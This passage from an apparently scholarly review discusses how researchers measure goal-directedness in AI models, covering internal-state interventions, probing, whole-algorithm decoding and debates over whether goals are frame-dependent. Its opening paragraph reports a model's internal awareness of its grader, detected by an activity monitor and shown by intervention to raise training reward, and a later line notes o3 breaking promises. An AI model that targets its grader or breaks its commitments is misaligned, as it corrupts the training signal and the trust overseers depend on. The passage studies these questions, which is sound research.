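Researchers can sometimes establish that an internal state plays a causal role in a model's behaviour by intervening on that state. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic suppressed its Claude Fable 5 model's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. They also report that a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Internal evidence can thus suggest a possible goal that researchers wouldn't have thought to test from behaviour alone.

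MacDermott and colleagues considered a stronger method than probing, which is to work out the whole algorithm that a network has learned. If researchers could do this, they could see which variables the network would keep pursuing under distributional shifts. A complete algorithm determines what the system does with every possible input, so nobody would need to extrapolate from a sample. A decoded map with 70% of its squares correct provides far less information than a complete algorithm would.

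### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behaviour or internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They doubt internal states because different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, and because a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that learns to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without any internal state that represents cheese.

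They support the first reason with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about the methods in use, because most probes read a single network's activity as it runs, and raw weights are especially hard to interpret since many arrangements of them compute the same function. The experiment does suggest that an observer shouldn't expect a probe that works on one network to work on another.

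More generally, they argue that goals have no definite boundaries. They ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese would also go for a piece that replaced the original, a piece it could eat only later, or a piece in another grid.

The best reply is that these questions are about interventions, and each has a factual answer. An experimenter can swap the cheese, delay the meal or move the mouse to another grid, and see what it does. Putting cheese in the empty maze would show whether the wandering mouse was looking for it. But the facts don't determine which of these tests an observer should run, or how different two responses must be to count as different goals.

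On this view, goal-directedness is like speed, which can be measured, but only relative to a chosen reference frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues similarly that whether a system is an agent at all depends on prior commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But predicting behaviour doesn't require a perspective-free fact about agency. How often the late version of o3 breaks its promise under each belief is a fact about that model, however one defines a goal.

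The reply is less effective against Rajcic and Søgaard's point about several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other will reason. A mouse that sees its rival walk away must work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and MEG is defined for a single agent. An experimenter can script one mouse and test the other, as Abels and colleagues did with the partners in their games, but the tested mouse may behave differently towards a partner that adapts.

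Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For safety, they would rather watch systems in realistic simulations with many agents, without ascribing goals to them. This avoids disputes about what a goal is, but a simulation covers only the situations its designers include. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today would stay relevant only if its designers could predict how people will use them later.
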